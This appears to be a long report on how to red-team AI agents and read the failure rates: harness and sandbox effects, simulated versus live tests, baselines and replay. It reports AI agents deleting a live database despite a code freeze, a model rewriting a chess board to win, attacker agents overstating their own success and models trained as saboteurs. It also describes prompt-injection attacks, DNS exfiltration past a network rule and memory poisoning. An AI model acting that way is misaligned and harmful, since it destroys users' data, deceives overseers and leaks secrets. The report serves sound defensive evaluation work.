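Averaged over all five models, the harnesses looked almost identical. Claude Sonnet 5 also had nearly the same success rate in both. But Underhill reports that Kimi K2.6 succeeded about 1% of the time in the Claude harness and about 24% in deepagents. (TechTalks counts 22 wins in deepagents, or 22% of the planned 100 runs, so some runs may not have counted.)

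Much of Kimi's difference came from a faulty connection to the Claude harness. The harness uses Anthropic's message format, so Lasso had to put a translator between it and other companies' models, and Kimi's tool calls were lost there. Its attacks lasted an average of 14.3 turns in deepagents but only 1.0 in the Claude harness. Someone who saw only the 1% result might conclude that the targets were well defended, when Kimi had hardly attacked them.

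A fault on the target's side is just as misleading. If the office assistant's tool for sending files is broken, no attack can make it send a contract, and the red team may report that the assistant is secure. DTap contains a similar case, caused by a weak model rather than a broken tool. In customer-management work, third-party attacks on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded only 9.3% of the time, against 66.4% for GPT-5.2 in the same harness. But GPT-OSS-120B also completed only 4.2% of the ordinary tasks in that field, against 72.7% for GPT-5.2, so it could seldom carry out anyone's instructions, including an attacker's. Before counting failed attacks, a red team should have the agent complete a legitimate task with the same tools that the attack needs.

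Filters can cause a similar confusion. Lasso sent all the attackers' requests to their models through Microsoft's Azure service, which screens them for harmful content. On four missions, the filter blocked around 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks when it ran in deepagents and none when it ran in the Claude harness. Lasso attributes the difference to how the two harnesses format their requests. These blocks lowered the attacker's success rate in deepagents without any resistance from the target.

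Sometimes the harness changed which kind of attack worked but had little effect on the overall success rate. According to Underhill, attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar overall success in both harnesses, but attempts to extract hidden instructions worked much better in one and attempts to produce harmful content worked much better in the other. TechTalks suggests that the prompt's layout is responsible. Deepagents adds about 7,000 characters of its own instructions after the user's prompt, whereas the Claude harness puts most of this material in its tool descriptions. The explanation is plausible, but Lasso swapped whole harnesses and did not vary the layout separately.

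Lasso also had the attackers report whether they had succeeded. They reported 303 successes, of which an independent judge rejected 155, and they missed 30 real ones. Lasso's Michael Sromin told TechTalks that self-grading would have given a success rate of about 42% when the true rate was 25%. Those percentages can't refer to all 1,000 runs, since 303 reported successes would be 30% and the 178 real ones 18%. By either set of figures, the attackers overstated their success by about 70%. Sromin recommends planting a secret string in the target and checking whether it comes out, so that no judge has to interpret the result.

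### Permissions, network limits and stored data

In *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models* (May 2026), Red Hat's Roy Belio kept the model fixed and changed the controls around it. The agent ran in OpenClaw and used a version of Alibaba's Qwen that other developers had altered to refuse nothing. Belio chose it because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had refused every attack, which left the other controls untested.

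Belio sent 91 malicious prompts to the agent at each of three levels of control. At the first level, the agent's tools ran in the same environment as its passwords and keys, with no network limits. At the second, the tools ran in a separate sandbox without those credentials, and the only network access allowed was DNS lookups, which turn site names into addresses. The third level added a filter that screened incoming prompts for prompt injection.

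| Type of attack | No controls | Sandbox and network limits | Filter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Taking control of the server cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded instructions | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Escaping the sandbox | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Poisoning memory or settings | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

The ranges cover different tests of the same type of attack. Each test had only about six prompts, so small changes mean little. The rate for one memory attack rose from 17% to 33% when Belio added the filter, which could be one extra success in six. Zero successes in six attempts would also be weak evidence on its own, but the result for stolen credentials has a good explanation. The credentials were no longer where the tools ran, so the agent could not steal them.

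Anthropic makes the same argument on its engineering blog. Credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot be taken from it, whatever the model does. Training and filters only affect what an agent tends to do, though they can still be very effective. Anthropic reports that single prompt-injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. Red Hat's rates come from a model with no such resistance, so they show how much the surrounding controls can achieve alone, not how often an ordinary agent would fail.

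A limit also has to work as its designers intended. Belio's network rule allowed name lookups to any server on the internet, and Belio smuggled the contents of a system file out inside those lookups. The obvious fix, allowing only the address of the cluster's own lookup service, did not work because the system translates that address before it applies the rule. A red team that read the firm's network policy without testing it could easily miss this gap.

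The filter recognised prompts that tried to override the agent's instructions, but let through a plainly worded request to read a file and send it to an outside server. It had no information about who was asking or why, so it could not distinguish that request from legitimate work. Memory was even harder to protect. The agent is supposed to save notes for later sessions, so the sandbox also allowed it to save the attacker's notes, and the attack needed no network connection. Two copies of the office assistant with the same model and permissions could therefore behave differently because one had read a malicious email last week.

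### Where the attack enters the workflow

An agent that works in stages may weaken or strengthen an attack along the way. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), by a team from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, traced this through a research assistant made by NVIDIA. The assistant searches a user's documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary with further searches, and then writes a final report.

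The researchers put malicious text either in the user's request or directly into the search results. They scored the output after each of the three writing stages on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the attacker's goal was fully met). They ran 21 attacks in each of 22 scenarios, five times each, for a total of 2,310 runs and 6,930 scores.

The average for attacks in the search results fell from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report, while the average for attacks in the user's request went from 0.42 to 0.44. A likely reason is that the later stages rewrite the report around what the user asked for. They tend to drop a stray phishing link because it is off topic, but keep harmful material that the user requested.

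Ghosh and colleagues describe the change from 0.42 to 0.44 as amplification, but such a small change is weak evidence because a judge model produced many of the scores. On a sample of 99 final reports, the judge agreed exactly with human reviewers only 76.8% of the time. The fall from 0.38 to 0.17 is much more convincing. The paper reports that the last two stages reduced the risk by 68% and 65%, but two cuts of that size would have left a score of about 0.04, not 0.17. The percentages must therefore be the shares of the risk that remained after each stage.

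DTap has a clearer example of an attack that builds up in steps. In one scenario, the attacker plants several harmless-looking requests in a user's email, messages and calendar. One request is to change the user's emergency contact, another is to send that contact a deposit, and the attacker uses a calendar note to tell the agent to work through the list. By the time the agent makes the payment, the attacker's details are in a record that the agent has reason to trust. A test that inserted only one of these requests would probably find nothing wrong.

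Inserting an attack halfway through a workflow makes it easier to find the weak component. NVIDIA and Lakera put the attack text straight into the search results, so they knew it had reached the summariser even when the attack failed. But their scores apply only when the assistant has retrieved the text, so a firm that wanted to estimate the overall risk would have to multiply them by the chance of retrieval.

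The researchers also tried a fix at the last stage by telling the model to leave out links and text unrelated to the topic. This roughly halved the risk in the scenarios they chose, although at least one attack still fully succeeded in each. They did not measure whether the reports became less useful.

Fading gives a research assistant some protection, because its tools can only search and the harm it does is mostly in the report. It would help the office assistant much less, because if that assistant emails a contract to a stranger in the first stage, a clean summary at the end doesn't undo the disclosure.

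### Building a faithful copy

All these details affect the failure rate, so a test copy of an environment has to reproduce the ones that matter. DTap attempts this with simulated environments that imitate products such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Each one has its own database and a working interface, so an email that the agent sends in one step is still there in the next. The tools have the same names, descriptions, inputs and output formats as the official ones, or as widely used community versions where no official ones exist.

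The builders then fill the environment with invented emails and records that fit a user's profile. The attacker can add material only where a real outsider could. For example, it can send an email but can't edit a company's internal tickets. A reset function returns the environment to any saved state, so the researchers can run the same attack on several agents from an identical starting point. State checks then test for the harm, such as a payment to the attacker's account.

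DTap argues that its results will carry over to the real services because the interfaces match. This argument is reasonable but indirect, and the main text reports no comparison with a live service. The experiments do show that attacks carry over from one agent to another, since attacks developed against GPT-5.1 also worked on other companies' models and harnesses in the same simulated environments.

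A simulated copy of an environment contains only what its builders thought to include. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, measured how much this can matter for agents that automatically review code on GitHub, a site where developers store and share software. For each test, they created a temporary project on the real site, ran the agent, checked what had happened and deleted the project. Of the 69 attacks they tried, 14 worked. They then ran the same attacks in three simulators. AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 successful attacks and wrongly predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14.

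One of the missed attacks got the agent to read a settings file where GitHub's own software had stored a login credential. The simulators had no such file, so the agent followed the malicious instruction but got nothing back, and the simulator recorded the attack as failed. The false alarms occurred because the simulators lacked the sandbox and network limits that stop some attacks on the real site.

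InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail, so they missed every attack that succeeded. Overall accuracy would not have shown this problem, because most of the attacks did fail. The two simulators agreed with the live results 79.7% of the time, more often than AgentDojo at 73.9%.

DTap's researchers have some good answers to this objection. DTap was not one of the three simulators, and none of the three was designed for GitHub's system. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator with the missing details would do better, and say they are not rejecting simulation in general. Live tests also have limits, because nobody can let an agent make real payments or delete real customers' files thousands of times. Even *GitInject* departed from normal conditions in one respect, by changing the trigger for Google's agent so that the agent would have access to a project's secrets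 when it reviewed code from outsiders.

But matching the tools' interfaces would not have revealed the credential on GitHub, because the credential was a by-product of how the real system worked. A firm with a simulated copy of its office assistant should therefore repeat some of the attacks on the real mail system, using temporary accounts and worthless files. It should include attacks that failed in the copy as well as those that succeeded, because a detail missing from the copy is most likely to give false reassurance when an attack fails.

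## What should a failure rate be compared with?

A failure rate means little by itself, even when it is measured in a faithful copy of the firm's systems. Suppose the office assistant sends out 15 of 50 confidential files in a red-team test that uses planted emails. The firm may want to know whether the emails caused the leaks, whether its new filter would have stopped them, or whether last month's model did any better. It needs a different baseline to answer each question.

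| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The same task without the attack | Did the attack cause the harm, or does the system fail this often anyway? |
| A system with a defence added or removed | How much does the defence help, and what does it cost? |
| Errors and false alarms in ordinary use | How often do the system and its defences go wrong when nobody is attacking? |
| A positive control, which certainly has the fault | Would this test have found the fault? |
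| A matched control, which lacks only the suspected cause | Does this feature of the environment cause the harm? |
| The previous release on the same cases | Did the update make the system safer? |

### The same task without the attack

This baseline takes little extra work, because the red team has already built the task and only has to leave out the planted email. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) uses the term "benign utility" for the share of users' tasks that the agent completes without an attack, and "utility under attack" for the share it completes when malicious text is present.

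For some goals, the no-attack rate is bound to be zero. For example, the assistant would never email a contract to an address that only the attacker knows unless somebody told it to. The baseline matters when an ordinary mistake looks the same as a successful attack, such as when a file goes to the wrong customer or an agent deletes a record it should have kept.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that research on AI "scheming", meaning strategic attempts to pursue the wrong goals, often lacks such a baseline. It compares this work to the ape-language studies of the 1960s and 1970s, in which researchers collected striking examples without asking how often they would occur by chance. Even a model with no bad intent will make mistakes, so perfect behaviour is the wrong baseline. One study of how often AI agents "hacked" a game of chess included merely unexpected moves in its definition, so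 a bad move could be counted as cheating. This doesn't undermine the study's main result, since OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, which bad play would not easily explain.

Clean runs also reveal agents that look safe because they get very little done, like GPT-OSS-120B in DTap's tests. *ASPI* (2026) found that some models performed tasks almost as well as usual under attack, while others stalled even when the attack failed. Because models differ so much in ability, *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) compares each model's utility under attack with its own benign utility. All five attacks it tested lowered utility, and the more successful ones tended to lower it more, since an agent working on the attacker's task may not finish the user's.

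### What a defence costs

A red team measures what a defence contributes by running the same attacks with the defence on and off. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without the safeguards and 0.5% with them. A reader who saw only the 0.5% could not tell whether the model or the software around it was responsible for the low rate.

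The comparison can also make a good result less impressive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests of auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks the coding agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts worked against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the equivalent safeguard in Codex.

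Without auto mode, however, the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI's safeguard cut the rate from 19.03% to 5.83%, which is 95 fewer successful attacks in 720 attempts. The test therefore gives good evidence that the Claude models resisted these attacks better, but much stronger evidence that OpenAI's safeguard works than that auto mode works.

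A defence can also lower the attack success rate by stopping the agent from doing its job. *CT0* (2026) tested guards on AgentDojo tasks. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 in 64 to 4, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks completed from 23 in 32 to 13. With a second guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 ordinary tasks. A filter that matched fixed text patterns blocked every attack, but it cut the number of tasks completed under attack from 42 in 64 to 18. The test used only two fixed attacks, so an attacker who could reword them might get past the filter.

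*PIPETTE* (2026) suggests why detectors make agents fail so many of their users' tasks. When several of them find something suspicious in an email or web page, they discard all of it, including information the agent needs for the task. A false alarm has the same effect when there is no attack. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an AgentDojo result in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%. It also reports that most papers on defences for agents' memory give only the attack success rate.

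Some defences avoid most of this loss in task completion. *Kairos* (2026) reports that its defence reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%, and that the defended agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% for the undefended one. On more open-ended work, the defended agent completed 37.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% with no defence. Two rival defences had similarly low attack success rates, so that measure alone would not show that agents using them completed only 0.6% and 5.8% of their tasks under attack.

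### Errors and false alarms in ordinary use

Test tasks give only a rough estimate of how much a defence hinders legitimate work, because the people who wrote them chose which kinds of work to include. Real traffic gives a better estimate. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports how often a set of safety classifiers refused requests in the first week after deployment. Some of those refusals would have been correct, so the refusal rate is not a false-alarm rate.

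Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports false alarms and misses separately. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, and Anthropic counts these blocks as false alarms. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier's first stage alone let through 6.6% of those actions but would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls.

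Whether a false-alarm rate of 0.4% is low enough depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The classifier would stop about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. Anthropic makes these mistakes less disruptive by telling the agent to look for a safer route instead of ending the session.

Whether auto mode's 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what would have happened without it. Anthropic calls it a big improvement for people who had switched off all approval prompts, and arguably worse for people who read every prompt carefully. To test how carefully people read prompts, the company later paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the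 same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were working on other people's projects and may have been less careful than a developer whose own database was at risk.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because nobody assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

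### Would the test have found the fault?

When a red team finds nothing, the system may be sound or the test may be unable to detect the problem. A positive control helps to separate these explanations. The firm could give the red team a second copy of the assistant with a secret instruction to forward any contract a supplier mentions. If the team misses that fault, its clean report on the real assistant is only weak evidence that the assistant is sound. *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits a technique for changing a model's behaviour from the inside, puts its positive controls before its main audit because a negative result cannot be interpreted until the test has produced a positive result.

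In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own checks. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two models without that training. An automated red-teaming agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to review the results, and identified all five correctly.

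Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its summaries. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing tools on models with planted hidden behaviours. It also counts how many of a tool's individual outputs contain strong evidence, because a tool can find the right evidence without anyone drawing the right conclusion from it.

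The choice of comparison affected this experiment too. The two benign models misbehaved more than the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that customers used, and their scores overlapped with those of two saboteurs. Compared with the customers' version, all three saboteurs and both benign models would have stood out. Treutlein and colleagues also stress that the saboteurs did not try to hide, so the result doesn't show that the audit would catch a saboteur that did.

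### Matched controls and ROGUE-AI

Repeating a test without the attack shows whether the attack matters, but many failures have no attacker. A matched control does the same for any suspected cause. *AgentLSD* (2026) gives AI security agents pairs of hacking challenges, one clean and one with a trap. Both versions have the same application code, weakness and solution, so a lower success rate on the version with the trap suggests that the trap caused the drop.

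*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses matched controls to investigate past incidents. Its system, ROGUE-AI, is a team of AI agents that finds public reports of harm by other AI agents, rebuilds each incident offline, and makes a second copy without the reported cause. Models then work in both copies, and a state check determines whether they did any harm.

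The researchers treat a report as a causal claim, which means that the agent does harm more often when the blamed hazard is present. For a model M, harm h and hazard H, they write the effect as

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

The "do" means the experimenters add or remove the hazard themselves. The effect is the harm rate with the hazard minus the harm rate without it. GPT-5.6-luna, one of OpenAI's models, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and 1 of 549 without it (0.2%), an effect of 17.7 percentage points.

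A rebuild has two copies, one with the hazard and a control without it. The difference in their harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect on the tested model in that rebuild if three conditions hold. First, the hazard must be reachable, so that a sufficiently reckless agent would cause the harm. Second, the harm must be impossible without the hazard, so that even a reckless agent can't cause it in the control. Third, the two copies must differ only in the hazard.

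The last two conditions require the rebuild to resemble the original incident. An agent doing the task normally must come across the hazard, under no more pressure than the report describes. Every element must come from the report or its primary sources, with neutral defaults filling any gaps. Code tests the first three conditions, partly by running scripted agents, some reckless and some careful. A model from a different company than the builder's checks how the agent reaches the hazard, and both the code and this model check that nobody has added a rule or hint.

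The second condition limits what the control can show about the model's judgment. If the harm cannot happen without the hazard, the control's harm rate should be near zero whatever the model does. A low rate confirms that the researchers built the control properly and that the harm had no other route. The harm rate with the hazard present is a better measure of the model's judgment.

### The Replit database

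In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a Replit customer, during a code freeze. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. According to the report, it happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site.

In the ROGUE-AI version, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search for executives in a demonstration application. According to a file in the project, the preview, test and live versions all share one database. The test suite begins by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that follows good practice and runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. The matched control has the same task and code freeze, but its tests create their tables in a temporary database.

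Models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This is good evidence that a shared database can turn a routine action into a serious loss, but weaker evidence about what happened at Replit, where the agent may have reached the same database in another way.

The overall rate of one half also averages over large differences between models. GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the records, either in the main runs or in 60 further sessions, so the other four models must have deleted them in more than half of their runs on average. Given the same case, the agents in two deployed products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both stopped to ask permission. The effect therefore depends on the model and the harness as well as the database.

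### What the main runs found

Wang and colleagues began with 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They checked the records against better sources, corrected 76, and found two that the sources contradicted. In one of those, a headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents.

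Wang and colleagues ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, three times each in every condition. Depending on the model, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions.

They then sorted the replications using a statistical test of how likely such a gap would be if the hazard made no difference. With 15 sessions in each condition and no harm in the control, four harmful sessions would only just reach the usual 5% threshold, and the researchers set a stricter standard because they ran so many tests. They rated 32 replications as supported and another 23 as suggestive, because harm occurred in those 23 but too rarely to pass the test. In 51, no model caused the harm, and the remaining 2 had no control.

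The paper's headline figure, that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications, includes later retests as well as the main runs. In the main runs, 57 of the 108 replications (53%) had at least one session that ended in harm. The researchers then retested the other 51. Older or weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, made the reported mistake in 23 of them without any change to the rebuild. Another 16 reproduced the harm after revisions, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the original product. Adding these 39 to the 57 gives 96 out of 108, or 89%.

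Some revisions were sensible. In four cases the original product displayed images in the agent's replies, which let an attacker collect data without the user clicking anything, and the first rebuilds had left this out. The controls also received every change. But only the failed rebuilds went through this process, so it could only raise the total. The 89% is the share of replications in which at least one model caused the harm at least once in some version of the rebuild. For a firm choosing a current model, the 18% to 33% is more useful.

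The study also shows that a no-attack baseline can reveal important failures, as well as provide a number to subtract. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside a test or demonstration, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions where the hazard was untrusted text, such as a planted instruction, but caused harm in 26% of the sessions without an attacker. The researchers acknowledge that public reports are a skewed sample of what goes wrong. Even so, a red team that only sent the office assistant malicious emails could easily miss its most likely failures.

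One experiment tested whether warnings reduce harm, using an irrelevant note of the same length as a control. The researchers took cases in which a model usually failed and added a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would drop the live database. With the warning, Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other four models caused harm in up to 62% of sessions. With the irrelevant note, the five models' harm rates were still between 83% and 98%, so the extra text alone did not explain the improvement. This remedy only works for known hazards, because somebody has to know about the hazard to write the warning.

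Asking a simulated user to confirm risky actions prevented all the harm in the cases where the researchers tried it. GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 with no defence. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it. These figures come from different mixtures of cases, so they are only a rough guide to how confirmation affects task completion.

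### How far to trust the rebuilds

The most serious weakness is that Wang and colleagues did not have the companies' logs. Public reports seldom give the model's version, its instructions, or what the agent had read before the harmful step, so anyone who rebuilds an incident from them has to guess these details. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) found a similar gap in its review of 22 incidents. For nine of them, it was unclear from the reports whether the agent could have done its job by permitted means.

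Two builders can guess differently when rebuilding the same incident, so the researchers had GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, most of which a Claude model had written. Overall harm rates were close, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new rebuilds and 11 of 33 for the old ones. But only 6 of the 11 pairs matched on whether the incident repeated, which is little better than a coin toss.

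Chance could explain some of the disagreement. If every rebuild had a one-in-three chance of harm in each of three sessions, two identical rebuilds would agree in only about 58% of cases, or 6.4 out of 11. But other results in the paper make this explanation less convincing. When the researchers ran 15 well-known cases another 30 times with GPT-5.6-luna, most produced harm either nearly every time or never. The details of the rebuild probably matter a great deal, so the average over many cases deserves more confidence than the verdict on any one incident.

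The repeated runs indicate that the main results were not flukes. Every case that had caused harm did so again, every case that had caused none still caused none, and 600 control sessions produced no harm. The researchers also ran ten of the cases involving destructive actions in Codex and Claude Code. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, compared with 3 and 4 for the same models in the researchers' own harness. All the products' failures came from one case, in which the agent copied the placeholders for files stored online and then deleted the originals.

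Another possibility is that models recognised famous incidents from their training data. Three models were given the opening of each of the 108 cases. Between them, they named the right incident for only 12, and those 12 were supported or suggestive about as often as the rest.

Some checks found faults in the study itself. In seven replications, including five of the supported ones, no control met the requirement to differ only in the hazard. In two other supported replications, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email counted as harm. At least 25 supported replications had neither fault. In a trial, the review process rejected all 8 faulty builds but also 11 of 18 sound ones.

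Twelve replications failed to reproduce the reported harm. Most of those reports leave out the conversation and tool outputs that led up to it, so Wang and colleagues don't conclude that the reports are false.

### Comparing one release with the next

A company that updates its model can rerun the old cases and compare the new failure rate with the previous version's. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes one such comparison. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. With a single attempt, the rates were 0.5% and 0.2%. The number of attempts has to match, because comparing Opus 4.8's single-attempt rate with Opus 5's rate over 15 attempts would make the newer model look four times as easy to attack.

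The safeguards have to match as well. In tests of Anthropic's browser agent without safeguards, the failure rate was 50.7% with Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% with Opus 4.8. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%. Comparing that figure with Sonnet 4.6's 50.7% would wrongly attribute the effect of the safeguards to the newer model.

Newer models aren't always safer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than Anthropic's other recent models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Averaging the results of both kinds of test could have hidden the decline.

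ROGUE-AI allows case-by-case comparison. Wang and colleagues used it to audit Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard and in 1 of 328 control sessions. The five earlier models had rates of 15% to 35% on the same cases. Sonnet 5.5 avoided the harm in five replications in which at least four of the earlier models caused it, including the one with the online files.

The audit covered only 63 of the 108 replications. In 30 of the others, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies when the hazard was present, and a setup error removed the remaining 15. Restricting the earlier models to the same 63 was the right choice, but the 12% figure can't be generalized to all 108. A customer might count the filtered cases as successes for the deployed system because an agent that receives no reply does no damage, or as failures because the agent also does no work.

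The improvement is also less certain than it looks from the averages. The 95% interval for Sonnet 5.5 runs from 9% to 18%, which includes the best earlier model's average of 15%. Sonnet 5.5 had also built most of the replications, which might have helped it or made no difference.

Old cases can also understate a new release's failure rate because they may be tailored to earlier models. When Anthropic searched for scenarios in which its models misbehaved, it found that the scenarios often contained details fitted to the models it was searching with. A different model might have the same weakness but fail only in a slightly different scenario. A lower rate on the old cases could mean that the model has improved, or just that nobody has searched for its weak points yet. Rerunning old cases is a good way to catch failures that have come back, but comparing two releases, like retesting after a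 repair, also requires new attacks on the newer one.

### When a baseline expires

A baseline is valid only if nothing except the thing under test has changed. If the firm gives its assistant a new model in June, it can no longer use May's failure rate to measure the effect of the June filter.

How much the firm must rerun depends on the change. A new model can alter every choice the assistant makes, so the firm should repeat both the ordinary tasks and the attacks, but it can keep the test environment and the state checks. A new tool also affects ordinary tasks, because the assistant may start using it for work it used to do another way. The firm should also add attacks that target the tool. After tightening a filter, the firm should measure false alarms again and have the red team look for ways around the filter.

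Changes to permissions are sometimes easier to test. If the firm stops the assistant's account from sending files to strangers, a script that tries to send one can confirm that the block works, without running the model. Adding a permission takes more work, because an attack that used to fail at the last step, when the mail server refused the file, may now succeed. The red team should therefore repeat the attacks that failed as well as those that succeeded.

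Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out how much of this an organisation can avoid by using its existing logs. They consider an agent whose actions each receive a risk score, and a proposed gate that blocks any action above a threshold. In their example, the four actions in a session score 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the gate blocks anything above 0.94, so it would block the third action. The log shows what would happen up to that point. If the gate then ends the session, the organisation can work out the outcome, provided the log records whether any harm came before or after the third action. If the gate lets the agent try something else, the log can't show what the agent would do, because none of its actions were blocked when the log was recorded.

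Sessions in which the new gate would never have acted need no rerun. Zhao and colleagues tested this with an agent that runs commands in a sandbox. They could not decide from a log of 7,200 sessions whether to adopt either of two gates that allow retries. When they restarted only the blocked sessions, from copies of the sandbox saved at the moment of the block, they reached the same decisions as in a live test with half as many calls to the agent.

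The firm can give a new model the logged inputs and keep the old results for sessions in which the model acts exactly as its predecessor did. Every other session needs a fresh run, evidence from similar cases, or a worst-case estimate.

The method assumes that the agent doesn't know about the new gate and that nothing else has changed. In the experiments, telling the agent about the gate made the predictions wrong. The second assumption can fail without the firm noticing, because a supplier may change the model or its filters and keep the same name. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that safety filters sent some of that model's questions to an older model, and its accuracy on a science test fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A score measured with the filters on may no longer apply once the filters change, but the public can't use the model without them.

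A baseline can become outdated within weeks. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026, and Anthropic published the results on 7 August. According to a footnote, OpenAI had released a new version of its safeguard the week before publication, so the 5.83% may already have been out of date when it was published.

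## What must be recorded so that a finding can be replayed?

AI systems change so quickly that someone checking a red-team finding may be testing a different system from the one that failed. Suppose the office assistant's red team reports that a planted email made the assistant leak a contract outside the firm. A month later, an engineer sends the same email and nothing happens. The firm may have fixed the fault, or the supplier may have changed the model. It's also possible that nothing changed and this attempt happened to fail, because the attack only ever worked some of the time. The red team's records determine which of these explanations the engineer can rule out.

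### Four ways to replay a run

People use the word "replay" for four different operations, and each needs a different record.

Rescoring applies a judge or a state check to the stored trace without rerunning anything else. If the firm decides that sending a contract to a former employee also counts as a leak, it can rescore its old traces. Zindi, which hosts data-science competitions, changed its rules partway through a red-teaming contest so that duplicated attacks would no longer inflate scores, then said it would rescore every submission. Rescoring can correct a wrong verdict only if the red team kept the necessary evidence. If it saved the chat but not the mail server's log, a later judge can't determine whether the contract was actually sent.

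Re-execution repeats the recorded tool calls in a fresh copy of the environment, without running the model. For the office assistant, the harness would open the contract and send it to the same address. This shows whether those actions get the file past the mail server and, after a repair, whether the new block stops them, but not whether the assistant would make the same calls again. The copy has to match the original closely. If the recorded call opens file 4127 and the copy numbers its files differently, the call will fail for a reason unrelated to security.

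A third option is to restore the starting state and let the model choose its actions again. Only this option shows how often the email tricks the assistant. The team can restart when the email arrives or just before the harmful step. The later restart is quicker, but it only estimates how often the assistant sends the contract after opening it.

Finally, the team can rerun the model's decision with one condition changed. For example, it might delete the sentence that says the email is from the finance director and see whether the assistant still obeys. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, calls this counterfactual replay. Solozobov proposes changing what a monitor can see, whether the system grants a permission, which policy applies, and whether the input contains hints of a test. ROGUE-AI's matched controls similarly remove the suspected hazard.

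One pair of runs can't show that the change mattered. If the email works 30% of the time and deleting the sentence has no effect, there is still a 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% chance that the original succeeds and the edited version fails. The team therefore needs many runs of each version.

Checking a stored record is also much faster than running the agent again. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) timed both in *Actions with Receipts*, using agents that answer questions from documents. Reloading and checking a saved run took 1.31 milliseconds, while rerunning the agent took 16.88 seconds, about 13,000 times as long. At those speeds, a firm could recheck every trace it has but would have to choose which runs to repeat.

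### Which question does a replay answer?

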